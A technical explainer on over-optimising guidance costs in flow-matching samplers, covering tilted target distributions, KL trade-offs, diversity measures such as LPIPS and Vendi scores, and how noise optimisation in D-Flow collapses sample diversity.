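# Over-optimising a guidance cost in flow-based samplers, and the loss of sample diversity

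## Flow-based samplers, guidance costs and sample diversity

A flow-based sampler is a generative model that turns random noise into data, such as images, molecules or robot action plans, by moving each random point along a learned velocity field. Users often want the samples to have a particular property, such as fitting a prompt, and they express this as a guidance cost, which is a function that is low for samples with that property. Over-optimisation means lowering the cost beyond the point where the samples still represent the intended target, or still improve on what the user wants. Its most visible symptom is a loss of diversity, in which samples cluster in a few low-cost regions and leave out most of what the original model could produce.

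In *Test-Time Scaling of Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, Lian, Zhao and Schön (2026) measured how much diversity is lost when sampling is guided by a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. They generated four images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image flow model, and scored them with ImageReward, a model that predicts human preference. Four independently generated images had an average reward of 1.081 and an average LPIPS distance, a measure of perceptual difference, of 0.688. In the guided runs, the sampler scored the four unfinished images at regular checkpoints, copied those that did well and dropped those that did badly. This raised the average reward to 1.282 but reduced the average distance to 0.154, leaving the four images nearly identical. On a second model, FLUX.1-dev, the distance fell from 0.605 to 0.187.

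In reinforcement learning, where flow models choose actions, this outcome is called policy collapse. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as over-optimising the reward until the model converges to a degenerate, low-diversity distribution.

### From noise to data along a velocity field

Most current flow-based samplers are trained with flow matching, introduced in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022) and in parallel work from the same year. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) lists images, video, speech, proteins and robotics among the uses of the method.

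Training needs only pairs of points. The procedure draws starting noise x0 from a standard Gaussian, a data point x1 from the training set and a time t between 0 and 1. It then marks a point on the straight line between them:

x_t = (1 − t)·x0 + t·x1

A neural network v sees x_t and t, and has to predict the direction of the line, x1 − x0. The loss is the squared error, averaged over many draws:

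E‖v(x_t, t) − (x1 − x0)‖²

Many training lines pass near any given point, and the network cannot match all their velocities. The best it can do is predict their average, v(x, t) = E[x1 − x0 | x_t = x] (*Improved Distributional Diffusion Models*, 2026). Because of this averaging, sample paths generally curve even though every training line is straight (*Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion*, 2026).

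To generate a sample, the model draws fresh noise x0 and solves the ordinary differential equation

dx/dt = v(x, t)

from time 0 to time 1. In practice a solver takes small steps, x_(t+Δt) = x_t + Δt·v(x_t, t). The Stable Diffusion 3 experiment used 50 of them. The equation contains no randomness, so the starting noise fixes the result. The function that takes one to the other is the flow map T, with x1 = T(x0). Image models usually run the flow in a compressed space, and a decoder then turns the endpoint into pixels.

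A one-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let the data take only two values, −1 and +1, equally often. The best velocity field is then

v(x, t) = (tanh(t·x/(1 − t)²) − x)/(1 − t)

At time 0 this equals −x, so every point first moves toward 0, the average of the data. Later the tanh term dominates and pushes positive points to +1 and negative points to −1. No path crosses zero, so the flow map sends all positive noise to the mode at +1 and all negative noise to the mode at −1.

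Guidance methods often need to evaluate a sample before it is finished, so they extrapolate along the current velocity to an endpoint estimate, x_t + (1 − t)·v(x_t, t). In the example, at time 0 this estimate is 0 for every starting point, even though 0 never occurs in the data. Early in sampling, a cost acts on an average of possible outcomes rather than on any real one.

Diffusion models are the older relatives of flow models. They learn the score, ∇log p_t(x), which is the direction in which noisy data at time t become denser. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Guidance of Flow Matching*, note that flow matching is equivalent to a diffusion model, apart from small differences in the noise schedule, when the source is Gaussian, the path is a simple weighted sum of noise and data, and training pairs the two independently. For the straight-line path, a general formula in Lee, Chang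 and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, reduces to

v(x, t) = x/t + ((1 − t)/t)·∇log p_t(x)

One can therefore convert a trained velocity into a score and back. Adding noise at each step and correcting the drift with the score makes individual paths random but leaves the distribution at every time unchanged. Researchers disagree about which family contains the other. Lipman and colleagues treat diffusion as an instance of flow matching, while *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* treats flow matching as an instance of diffusion. For guidance, the practical difference is that the usual flow sampler is deterministic.

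### The guidance cost and the tilted target

Write p for the base distribution, the one the model samples without guidance, and J for the guidance cost. Feng and colleagues define guided generation as sampling from p reweighted by e^(−J). With a weight λ on the cost, this gives the tilted target:

p_λ(x) = p(x)·e^(−λJ(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Lian and colleagues set λ = 10 in the Stable Diffusion 3 experiment. At that weight, an image that scores 0.2 higher on ImageReward becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, relative to the base model. If e^(−J) is the likelihood of an observation and λ = 1, the tilted target is the Bayesian posterior.

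The tilted target also solves an optimisation problem. Wang, Barreau and colleagues (2025), in *Source-Guided Flow Matching*, state the version with λ = 1. In general, p_λ is the distribution q that minimises

λ·E_q[J] + KL(q‖p)

The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far q has moved from p. Substituting the definition of p_λ gives λ·E_q[J] + KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_λ) − ln Z. The right-hand side is smallest when q equals p_λ, because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions.

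Exact guidance thus already balances low cost against closeness to the model. In the two-value example, suppose +1 costs nothing, −1 costs 1, and λ = 1:

| Distribution q | λ·E[J] | KL(q‖p) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 50% at each value | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Tilted target, 73% at +1 and 27% at −1 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.380 |
| Collapsed, 100% at +1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Full collapse has the lowest guidance cost but the worst sum, worse even than no guidance. A larger λ shifts the target towards the lower-cost mode, but it still keeps some of both modes at any finite λ.

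The KL term equals −E_q[ln p(x)] minus the entropy of q, which measures its spread. The entropy term protects variety, but it depends on the whole distribution. A method that improves one sample at a time can easily include the first term by penalising samples that are improbable under p. It cannot include the entropy, because a single point has no spread, so nothing stops every sample from moving to the same optimum.

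Work on fine-tuning usually puts the weight on the KL term instead. Lee and colleagues, for example, write the objective as expected reward minus α times the KL divergence. The optimum is the same tilted target when α = 1/λ.

### Where a cost can act

A cost can enter a sampler at several points, including the starting noise. Wang and colleagues prove that if x0 is drawn from a density proportional to p0(x0)·e^(−λJ(T(x0))), where p0 is the original noise distribution, the unchanged velocity field carries that density exactly to the tilted target. In the two-value example, this means drawing positive noise 73% of the time. D-Flow instead searches for individual noise points whose samples have low cost, which takes less computation.

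The cost can instead change the velocity field v through a guidance term g added at every step. Feng and colleagues derive the exact g, which is an average over all the endpoints a partly generated sample could still reach, each reweighted by its cost. Computing that average takes a lot of computation, so common methods replace it with the gradient of the cost at the single endpoint estimate. The error is small when the cost varies gently, or near the end of the path, where little uncertainty about the endpoint remains.

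Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters to account for the cost, so the model produces low-cost samples without steering at run time. Lee and colleagues show that many fine-tuning methods, though derived quite differently, amount to regressing the model's score towards the original score plus a guidance term.

Selection changes neither the noise nor the model. The simplest form, best-of-N, generates N samples and keeps the one with the highest reward. Sequential Monte Carlo, the method in the opening case, selects repeatedly during generation among partial samples called particles. Its weakness in flow models is that the flow is deterministic. Lian, Zhao and Schön (2026) point out in *PromptSMC* that two copies of a particle with the same prompt follow the same path to the same image, so extra copies explore nothing new.

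Resampling also reduces diversity by chance. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026), a study of language-model decoding, reports that the standard resampling rule eliminates about a third of the distinct lineages each time, even when all particles have equal weights. With four particles, any two survivors have different parents with probability 3/4. After six rounds, only about 18% of pairs would trace back to different starting noises, even without a guidance cost. Part of the collapse on Stable Diffusion 3 may therefore come from the resampling rule rather than from optimising the reward.

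In principle, each of these methods can sample from the tilted target, given an exact guidance term, a fully optimised KL-regularised objective or enough particles, respectively. The choice of where to apply the cost does not by itself cause collapse.

### Measuring diversity

Some measures compare generated samples with a reference set, and others compare them only with one another. For images, nearly all of these measures use features from a pretrained network rather than raw pixels.

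Precision and recall both require a set of reference samples. Precision is the share of generated samples that lie close to a reference sample, and recall is the share of reference samples that have a generated sample close by. Mode collapse typically gives high precision and low recall. However, recall only measures whether a region is covered at all, so a mode that shrinks from half of the generated samples to one in fifty may still count as fully covered.

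The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, fits a Gaussian to the features of each set and compares the means μ and covariances Σ:

FID = ‖μ1 − μ2‖² + Tr(Σ1 + Σ2 − 2(Σ1Σ2)^½)

FID is the hardest of these numbers to interpret because it mixes quality with variety, so blurred images and missing modes both raise it. If the reference is the unguided model, the change that the user asked for raises it too. FID is also above zero when both sets of images come from the same model. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) reports an FID of 14.49 between two sets of unoptimised images, in an analysis with 1,125 images. This baseline can be far higher when FID is computed prompt by prompt. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 212 to 589 for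 the base model against itself, depending on the prompt set.

Covariance error, the size of the difference between the two covariance matrices, measures spread separately from quality but ignores the distribution's shape. The two-value data from earlier have mean 0 and variance 1, like the Gaussian noise that the flow starts from, so neither covariance error nor a Fréchet distance computed on the raw values can distinguish them.

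The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Its usual squared-distance version gives about 0.64 for this pair. Wang and colleagues use it in two-dimensional tests, where they can approximate the true guided distribution with up to 10,000 samples. Nobody has such a reference for images, and the distance becomes hard to estimate as the number of dimensions grows.

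Pairwise perceptual distances need no reference. LPIPS compares two images using the internal features of a vision network, and DreamSim does the same with features tuned to human judgements of similarity. Researchers average the distances over all pairs from one prompt or, like Liu and colleagues, compute the variance of DreamSim features in batches of 16. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on an aesthetic reward with ReFL, which sends reward gradients back into the model, the reward rose from 5.99 to 10.00 and the DreamSim variance fell from 23.12 to 5.59. Pairwise distances are good for detecting near-copies but poor for counting modes, because two distant groups of near-copies keep about half the average distance of a fully varied set. Visual artefacts can also raise the distances.

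The Vendi score comes closer to a count, because it gives an effective number of distinct samples. It takes the matrix of similarities between n samples, divides it by n, and computes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. Identical samples score 1 and n wholly dissimilar samples score n. The score depends on the features used to measure similarity. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts before and after fine-tuning FLUX with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. With features from DINO, a general-purpose vision network, the score fell by 45%, from 5.14 to 2.82. With features from PickScore, the reward model used in training, the score for the same images fell by 5%, from 1.15 to 1.09. The choice of features can also reverse a ranking. Two variants of the team's remedy scored 6.88 and 5.44 with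 DINO features, but 3.94 and 7.33 with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

Small samples limit all of these measures. A mode that holds 5% of the distribution will be missing from 44% of batches of 16 samples drawn fairly from that distribution, and from 81% of batches of four. We therefore cannot infer collapse from a mode missing in one batch, or coverage from four varied images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a fluid-flow task where slow sampling limited them to 25 samples per method. They could check whether individual solutions were valid, but had little basis for judging whether a method captured the whole family of solutions.

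### Intended narrowing and excess loss

Guidance is supposed to remove some of the base model's outputs. Suppose a model draws ten breeds of cat and ten breeds of dog equally often, and the cost is zero for cats and very high for dogs. A good sampler drops the dogs, so a Vendi score that treats breeds as wholly distinct should fall from 20 to 10. If the output then shrinks to two breeds of cat, the score falls to 2, but the cost gives no reason for this further loss. A comparison with the base model doesn't separate the intended loss from the unintended one, so the fair baseline is the tilted target.

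The target also supplies an exact test. For two samples x and y with equal cost, the factor e^(−λJ) cancels:

p_λ(x)/p_λ(y) = p(x)/p(y)

At any weight, then, guidance should preserve the base model's proportions among samples with equal cost. For example, if Siamese and Persian cats have the same cost, their ratio should not change. If a sampler produces some other distribution q, the identity behind the variational form shows that its sum of weighted cost and KL divergence exceeds the minimum by exactly KL(q‖p_λ), which measures how far q is from p_λ. In the two-value table, this excess is 0.693 − 0.380 = 0.313 nats for the collapsed sampler.

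A cost that ranks some cats above others, perhaps for reasons unrelated to being a cat, narrows the target distribution itself. The sampler may then match its target and still disappoint the user because the cost is a poor proxy for what the user wants, a failure described by Goodhart's law. More diversity is not always better, either. One of the DINO-based settings in Tan and colleagues' experiments has a Vendi score of 6.88, compared with 5.14 for the base model, but without the tilted target as a reference, we can't tell whether the extra diversity is a recovery or a new distortion.

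Few experiments on large models can sample the tilted target, so researchers usually have to use indirect evidence to separate intended from excess loss of diversity. In the opening case, when Lian and colleagues gave each resampled particle fresh noise, the distance between images recovered from 0.154 to 0.367, while the reward fell only from 1.282 to 1.268. The more varied images kept 93% of the gain in reward, so the extra loss of diversity without fresh noise had added very little reward. The distance was still below the unguided 0.688, and we can't tell from these figures how much of that remaining gap is intended.

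## How the weight on the cost narrows the target distribution

The tilted target narrows as the weight λ grows, so even an exact sampler produces less diverse samples than the base model. Assuming exact sampling, we can calculate how much diversity each value of λ removes.

### A Gaussian example

Let the base distribution be a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, N(0, 1), and let the cost be J(x) = (x − 2)²/2. The cost is zero at x = 2, which is two standard deviations from the base mean. The tilted target is then

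p_λ(x) ∝ exp(−x²/2 − λ(x − 2)²/2)

The exponent is quadratic in x, so the target is also Gaussian. Completing the square gives

p_λ = N(2λ/(1 + λ), 1/(1 + λ))

The expected cost is half the mean squared distance from 2. That distance has a part due to the mean, which falls short of 2 by 2/(1 + λ), and a part due to the variance:

E[J] = 2/(1 + λ)² + 1/(2(1 + λ))

For a Gaussian with mean m and variance s², the KL divergence from the base is m²/2 + (s² − 1 − ln s²)/2. The first term comes from moving the mean and the second from narrowing the spread.

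| λ | Mean | Variance | Expected cost | KL from base (nats) | KL from moving | KL from narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 2.32 | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 3.77 | 1.96 | 1.81 |

Increasing the weight λ at first mainly shifts the mean of the distribution. Going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 lowers the expected cost by 1.75, and most of the added KL comes from the shift of the mean. Going from λ = 9 to λ = 99 lowers the expected cost by only 0.065, and about three quarters of the added KL comes from narrowing. By then the mean is already close to 2, so the cost falls mainly because the spread shrinks.

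The distribution narrows only in directions where the cost varies. If x had a second, independent coordinate that the cost did not depend on, that coordinate's variance would stay at 1 for every weight.

### The price of a lower cost

The pattern in the table follows from two identities that hold for any base distribution and any cost, provided the averages exist. Differentiating the normalising constant Z gives d ln Z/dλ = −E[J], where E is the average under p_λ. The density at each point therefore changes at the rate

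dp_λ(x)/dλ = p_λ(x)·(E[J] − J(x))

Points that cost less than the current average gain probability, and points that cost more lose it. Multiplying by J(x) and integrating gives the first identity:

dE[J]/dλ = −Var(J)

For the second, the definition of p_λ gives KL(p_λ‖p) = −λE[J] − ln Z. When we differentiate this, the two terms in E[J] cancel, which leaves

dKL/dλ = λ·Var(J)

Dividing the rate at which KL divergence rises with λ by the rate at which expected cost falls shows that each further unit of cost reduction adds λ nats of KL divergence. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, states the equivalent result for rewards, that λ is the slope of KL divergence plotted against expected reward.

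In the Gaussian example, Var(J) = 4/(1 + λ)³ + 1/(2(1 + λ)²), which is 0.625 at λ = 1. Raising λ from 1 to 1.1 lowers the expected cost by 0.058 and increases the KL divergence from the base distribution by 0.061 nats. This is 1.05 nats per unit reduction in expected cost, midway between the two weights. Between λ = 9 and λ = 99, the average is about 22 nats per unit.

In *A consensus-based model for global optimization and its mean-field limit*, Pinnau, Totzeck and colleagues (2016) write the first identity in terms of two independent samples. As the weight increases, the expected cost falls at a rate equal to half the average squared difference in cost between them. More weight therefore reduces the expected cost only while samples still differ in cost, and it does so by removing those differences.

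Dymetman shows that, among all distributions with the same expected reward, the tilted target has the smallest KL divergence from the base. Suppose a sampler in the Gaussian example reaches the expected cost of 0.07, but with a variance of 0.02 instead of 0.1. Its mean must then be about 1.65, and its KL divergence from the base is 2.83 nats. This is 0.51 nats more than the tilted target's 2.32, with no reduction in expected cost.

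### When a small difference in cost decides everything

Suppose the base model has two equally probable modes, and every sample has a cost of 1.0 in the first and 1.1 in the second. Under the tilted target, the first mode is e^(0.1λ) times as probable as the second, so its share is 1/(1 + e^(−0.1λ)). The effective number of modes in the table is the exponential of the entropy of the two shares.

| λ | Share of cheaper mode | Effective number of modes | Expected cost | KL from base (nats) |
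|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 1.050 | 0 |
| 1 | 52.5% | 2.00 | 1.048 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 1.79 | 1.027 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 1.04 | 1.001 | 0.65 |

At λ = 50 the second mode has almost disappeared, although the cost has fallen by less than 0.05. The cost gap between the modes is the same as at λ = 1, but the reweighting depends only on the product of the gap and λ. Weights also add up across rounds, so ten rounds of reweighting at λ = 5, as can happen during training, give the same target as one round at λ = 50.

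*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to argue that collapse can be the correct solution of the training objective. The paper describes a KL weight of 0.001, which corresponds to λ = 1,000, as common. At that weight, if the base model makes two answers equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. A sampler that matched this target perfectly would in practice never produce the second answer.

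A strong preference in the base model delays this outcome but does not prevent it. If the dearer mode is more common in the base model, the two modes have equal probability when

λ = ln(p_dear/p_cheap) / (J_dear − J_cheap)

GX-Chen and colleagues test this formula on a small example in which one mode has a reward of 0.75 and another, about 6.7 times rarer in the base model, has a reward of 1.0. According to the formula, the two modes are equally likely at λ ≈ 7.6. In their simulation, the mode that is more common in the base model was still more likely at λ = 6.7, but the rarer one was more likely at λ = 10.

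Having many alternatives also delays collapse, but not by much. With two equally common modes and a cost gap of 0.1, the lower-cost one reaches a 99% share at λ ≈ 46. If it competes with 99 such modes instead of one, it reaches that share at λ ≈ 92. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on language-model training, proves more generally that, for any share below 100%, the best strategy holds at least that share once the reward gap divided by the KL weight passes a finite threshold.

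*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, and proves that the optimum gives every option a nonzero probability if the base does. This is compatible with the narrowing described in this section because the two results define collapse differently. In the two-mode example at λ = 50, the higher-cost mode keeps a probability of 0.67%, yet 90% of batches of 16 samples would not contain it. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) has a better definition for diversity in practice. It counts collapse as a large fall in the effective number of valid modes, even if no mode's probability reaches zero.

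λ alone is a poor predictor of how severe the narrowing will be, because the narrowing also depends on the scale of the cost and on the base model. Multiplying the cost by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. Dymetman considers a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest, with the aim of making 90% of outputs valid. This requires λ ≈ 4.4 if 10% of the base model's outputs are valid, 2.2 if half are, and 0 if 90% already are. Comparing samplers at equal expected cost is therefore more informative than comparing them at equal λ.

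### The limit of infinite weight

As λ grows without bound, the tilted target concentrates on the points with the lowest cost. The remaining diversity depends on how many such points there are and on the shape of the cost around them.

If the minimiser is unique, the target shrinks to that point. In the Gaussian example the point is x = 2, and the KL divergence grows without limit, roughly as ½ ln λ. Pinnau and colleagues use this collapse deliberately in an optimisation method that moves a swarm of particles towards a weighted average of their positions. The weights are e^(−αJ), and a large α brings the average close to the minimiser.

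Dymetman shows that if the lowest cost covers a region with positive probability under the base model, the limit is instead the base distribution restricted to that region, and the KL divergence levels off at −ln of the region's base probability. In the earlier example of cat and dog breeds, all ten cat breeds would remain and the KL divergence would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

Several isolated minimisers with exactly the same cost share the probability unequally. Near a minimiser x_i, the cost rises approximately as a quadratic whose curvature is given by the Hessian H_i, the matrix of second derivatives. Laplace's method, which University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Integral Asymptotics* sets out for one dimension, approximates the integral of p·e^(−λJ) around each minimiser by a Gaussian integral. The common factors cancel, and the limiting shares are

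w_i ∝ p(x_i)/√det(H_i)

A minimiser thus has a larger share if the base density there is higher or the cost around it is flatter. *A variational framework for modal estimation* (Le Minh, Arbel and colleagues, 2026) proves the effect of flatness for a uniform base and shows that the covariance within each mode shrinks approximately as H_i^(−1)/λ. Equal shares are the exception, because they require all the determinants to be equal (*Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles*, 2025).

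This is consistent with the rule that guidance preserves the base model's proportions among samples of equal cost. That rule applies to the density at individual points, including the minimisers. A mode's share also includes the points around its minimiser, and a flatter mode has more points whose cost is almost as low.

In one dimension, if the base densities are equal, a minimiser with four times the curvature of another receives half as much probability. The effect compounds with dimension. In 1,000 dimensions, a curvature difference of 1% in every direction gives the flatter minimiser 99.3% of their combined probability. Even an exact sampler may therefore not keep several modes at high weights when their minimum costs are equal.

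Minimisers can also form a continuous curve or surface, for instance when the cost measures how far a sample violates an equation. *Laplace's Method Revisited* (Hwang, 1980) shows that the limiting distribution then puts all its probability on the pieces of highest dimension. If the minimisers consist of a smooth curve and a separate point, the point's share of the probability falls to zero in proportion to 1/√λ.

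Along the curve, the probability is higher where the cost rises more gently to either side, so the limit depends on how the user writes the constraint. Let F(x) = 0 be the equation and g(x) a positive function. The costs F(x)² and (g(x)·F(x))² are zero at the same points, but the second puts less probability where g is large. *On quantitative Laplace-type convergence results for some exponential probability measures* (De Bortoli and Desolneux, 2021) proves that, for a natural class of soft constraints, the limit differs from the distribution that satisfies the constraint exactly while staying closest to the base in KL divergence. A very large weight therefore does not always give the same distribution as a hard constraint, even when sampling is exact.

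### One right answer or many

Narrowing is desirable when there is one unknown true value and the weight reflects the evidence about it. In the Gaussian example, suppose that x is a physical quantity and that an instrument with unit noise gives a reading of 2. The target at λ = 1 is then the Bayesian posterior. Nine independent readings with an average of 2 give the target at λ = 9, whose variance of 0.1 correctly describes the remaining uncertainty. In *The Exponential Rates of Convergence of Posterior Distributions*, Fu and Kass establish more generally how fast the posterior concentrates around its mode as observations accumulate.

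The same narrowing is wrong if the user has only one reading and sets λ = 9 to fit it more closely, because the sampler then in effect counts that reading nine times. The central 95% of samples would lie between 1.18 and 2.42, but under the correct posterior, N(1, 0.5), the true value falls in that interval only about 38% of the time.

Many other tasks have no single correct output to recover. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes problems with many solutions of comparable quality, where the aim is to represent a diverse set of them. In such tasks, as in the cat example, the weight should remove bad outputs without reducing the variety of good ones.

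Whether one weight can suppress unacceptable samples and keep both good modes depends on the gaps in cost. Suppose the two-mode example had a third, unacceptable mode with a cost of 2.0 and the same base probability. At λ = 5, the two acceptable modes would have shares of 62% and 38%, and the unacceptable one would have 0.4%, because the gap in cost between good and bad is about ten times the gap between the two good modes. If the unacceptable mode instead cost 1.2, λ would have to be about 23 to bring its share below 1%, and the acceptable modes would then have shares of 90% and 9%. A smaller weight would let more bad samples through, and a larger one would remove still more of the second good mode. The problem is worse if the gap of 0.1 between the good modes is only an error in a proxy, since the weight amplifies it as strongly as a real difference in quality.

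## Optimising the starting noise

Optimising the starting noise can remove much more diversity than the narrowing of the tilted target does, because it searches for low-cost samples one at a time and is not designed to reproduce the target's spread. *D-Flow* (Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method for flow models and generalises earlier work on particular diffusion samplers.

### How D-Flow works

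D-Flow leaves the velocity field fixed and changes only the starting noise. A run goes as follows:

1. Draw x0 from the Gaussian noise distribution.
2. Solve the flow equation from time 0 to time 1 to get x1 = T(x0).
3. Compute the cost J(x1).
4. Differentiate the cost with respect to x0, working backwards through every step of the solver.
5. Move x0 a short way against this gradient and go back to step 2.

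The run stops after a set number of updates, or once the cost reaches a chosen level, and returns one sample. The user has to start a new run to get a second sample.

The cost can be any differentiable function. To restore a damaged image, Ben-Hamu and colleagues apply the known damage to x1 and measure the squared difference from the observed image. To design a molecule, they use the squared difference between a predicted property and its desired value. The searches are slow, usually taking 5 to 15 minutes on one GPU for a 128×128 ImageNet image, and up to 40 minutes per sample for large text-to-image and text-to-audio models.

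For restoration tasks, the team often started from a blend of fresh noise and the observed image run backwards through the flow. In the main ImageNet tests, the image had a weight of only 0.1 in this blend, so two runs on the same image still started at 90% of the usual squared distance from each other. Because the starting points were this varied, any collapse has to come from the search.

### Why the samples stay plausible

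Let A be the Jacobian of the flow map, which is the matrix of derivatives of x1 with respect to x0. By the chain rule, the gradient of the cost with respect to the noise is Aᵀ∇J(x1). A small step of size η against this gradient changes the sample by approximately

δx1 = −η·A·Aᵀ·∇J(x1)

Ben-Hamu and colleagues show what A consists of. Write C_t for the covariance of all the endpoints that a partly generated sample could still reach at time t. For the straight-line path and a solver with equal steps of length h, A is the product, over all the steps, of the matrices

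((1 − t − h)/(1 − t))·I + (h·t/(1 − t)³)·C_t

where I is the identity matrix. Directions in which the possible endpoints vary get more weight than directions in which they hardly vary. In the last step, at t = 1 − h, the first term is zero and only the covariance remains.

This is easiest to see with Gaussian data. If the data have standard deviation s in some direction, the flow map multiplies that coordinate of the noise by s, and AAᵀ is exactly the data covariance. The sample moves by the full gradient step where s = 1, but by only one ten-thousandth of it where s = 0.01. The team calls this a projection onto the data manifold, the region where real data lie. In one demonstration, they started from a generated image of a bulbul, a songbird, and optimised the noise to match most of the pixels of a different image. The intermediate images showed other kinds of bulbul rather than degrading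 into pixel noise.

The projection does not keep samples different from one another, because the matrix AAᵀ for one sample does not depend on where the others are. It can even speed up the loss of diversity, because samples move fastest in the directions where the data vary most. If the cost is half the squared distance from a fixed point, and η times the weight λ is 0.1, then after 60 steps the variance of the samples falls by a factor of about 300,000 in a direction with s = 1, but by only 11% in a direction with s = 0.1.

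The protection against implausible samples also weakens as the optimisation runs longer. Ben-Hamu and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, every possible output comes from exactly one noise point, so restricting the search to outputs of the flow rules nothing out. If s = 0.1 and the lowest cost is at 2, 20 standard deviations from the data mean, then 60 gradient steps cover 6% of the distance and 5,000 steps cover 99%. L-BFGS, the optimiser they use, may get there sooner because it estimates the curvature of the cost and takes longer steps where the curvature is low.

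An experiment with D-Flow on QM9, a dataset of small molecules, shows some of this damage. D-Flow's average error in polarisability was 1.39, compared with 2.37 for the best of three models trained specifically for that property. However, an average of 59% of its molecules were stable, compared with 72% for the same model and solver without optimisation. All the valid molecules from these runs, which used at most 25 inner iterations, were distinct, but this is a lenient test of diversity because two molecules that differ by one atom count as distinct.

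### Minimising the cost instead of sampling

The Gaussian example from the previous section has base distribution N(0, 1) and cost (x − 2)²/2. The noise and the data have the same distribution, so the flow map is the identity, and a gradient step on the weighted cost is

x ← x − ηλ(x − 2)

Each step multiplies the distance from 2 by 1 − ηλ. After k steps from random starting noise, the samples have mean 2 − 2(1 − ηλ)^k and variance (1 − ηλ)^(2k). The table uses ηλ = 0.1. Its last column gives the variance of the tilted target that has the same expected cost.

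| Steps | Mean | Variance | Expected cost | Variance of tilted target at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 1.76 | 0.015 | 0.037 | 0.060 |
| 60 | 1.996 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

The optimised samples always have a smaller variance than they need for their cost, eventually by a factor of five. For any positive weight, no stopping time gives the tilted target. If we stop when the mean is right, the variance is the square of the target variance. For λ = 9, the mean is right after about 22 steps, when the variance is 0.01 instead of 0.1.

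The weight also now only multiplies the step size, so a smaller weight delays the collapse without changing where it ends. Deveney, Bogensperger and Wong (2026) reach a similar conclusion about image restoration in *Spanning Diffusion and Flow-based Posterior Sampling via Exact Gaussian Conditioning*. A Bayesian update balances the model's uncertainty against the noise in the observation, whereas D-Flow replaces this balance with a single step size that the user has to tune for each problem.

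Adding the penalty x0²/2, which is −ln p0(x0) up to a constant, makes the result depend on λ again but does not restore the spread. The minimum of λJ + x0²/2 is at 2λ/(1 + λ), the mean of the tilted target. Every run that converges ends at this point, so the variance is zero instead of 1/(1 + λ). An objective for single samples cannot include the entropy term that rewards spread, as the first section explained. Adding random noise of the right size to every gradient step would turn the search into Langevin sampling, which a later section covers.

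### What diversity remains

Three things can still keep optimised samples apart: their starting points, local minima and early stopping.

The two-value example shows the effect of local minima. Its flow map sends all positive noise to +1 and all negative noise to −1, so a small change in the noise does not change the sample, and the gradient of the cost is zero almost everywhere. D-Flow would leave half the samples at each value, whatever the weight, although the tilted target at λ = 1 has 73% at +1. If each mode had some width and the cost varied within it, the samples would move to the lowest-cost point of the mode where they started. The output would then contain both modes, but with no variation inside either. The proportions would also be wrong, because they depend on how much of the noise leads into each local minimum, not on the cost difference between the modes.

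Yang, Liem and colleagues (2025), in *DFLOW-SUR*, apply D-Flow to aircraft design and state that diverse outputs require separate runs from different noise. They optimised 200 starting points to find aerofoils with a lift coefficient of 0.7, and reduced the squared error from about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁸. The final error in the lift coefficient is therefore about 0.0001, which is useful only if the model that predicts lift is equally accurate. In a second task, on wings, the standard deviation of the lift-to-drag ratio was 0.70 when they optimised the noise, 1.02 when the cost gradient steered the velocity field, and 1.46 for conventional random designs. Much of this narrowing is intended, because the user asked for a particular ratio. We cannot tell from the ratio whether the shapes of the wings also became more alike.

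Early stopping is the easiest of the three to control. In their ImageNet restoration tests, Ben-Hamu and colleagues stopped each run once the sample matched the observation to a set level. For noisy observations, they set this level to what the known noise would produce. This prevents the search from fitting the noise, but the rule applies to each sample separately and does not guarantee diversity across samples.

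### Collapse on an S-shaped curve

Wang and colleagues tested D-Flow on a two-dimensional problem with a known correct distribution. Their flow model maps points from a circle to an S-shaped curve, and the cost J = 5|x[1] − x[2]| is lowest where the two coordinates are equal. The tilted target should therefore thin out gradually away from the line x[1] = x[2]. If the base density is roughly even where the curve crosses this line, the average gap between the coordinates should be about 0.2.

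They ran 60 steps of gradient descent from each starting point, and the samples concentrated on the line itself. The Wasserstein distance from the correct distribution also grew with running time, whereas importance sampling of the noise gave samples close to that distribution. It is unclear whether more optimisation caused the growth, because in the main two-dimensional test they varied running time by changing the number of network evaluations and reported only one setting for the number of optimisation steps.

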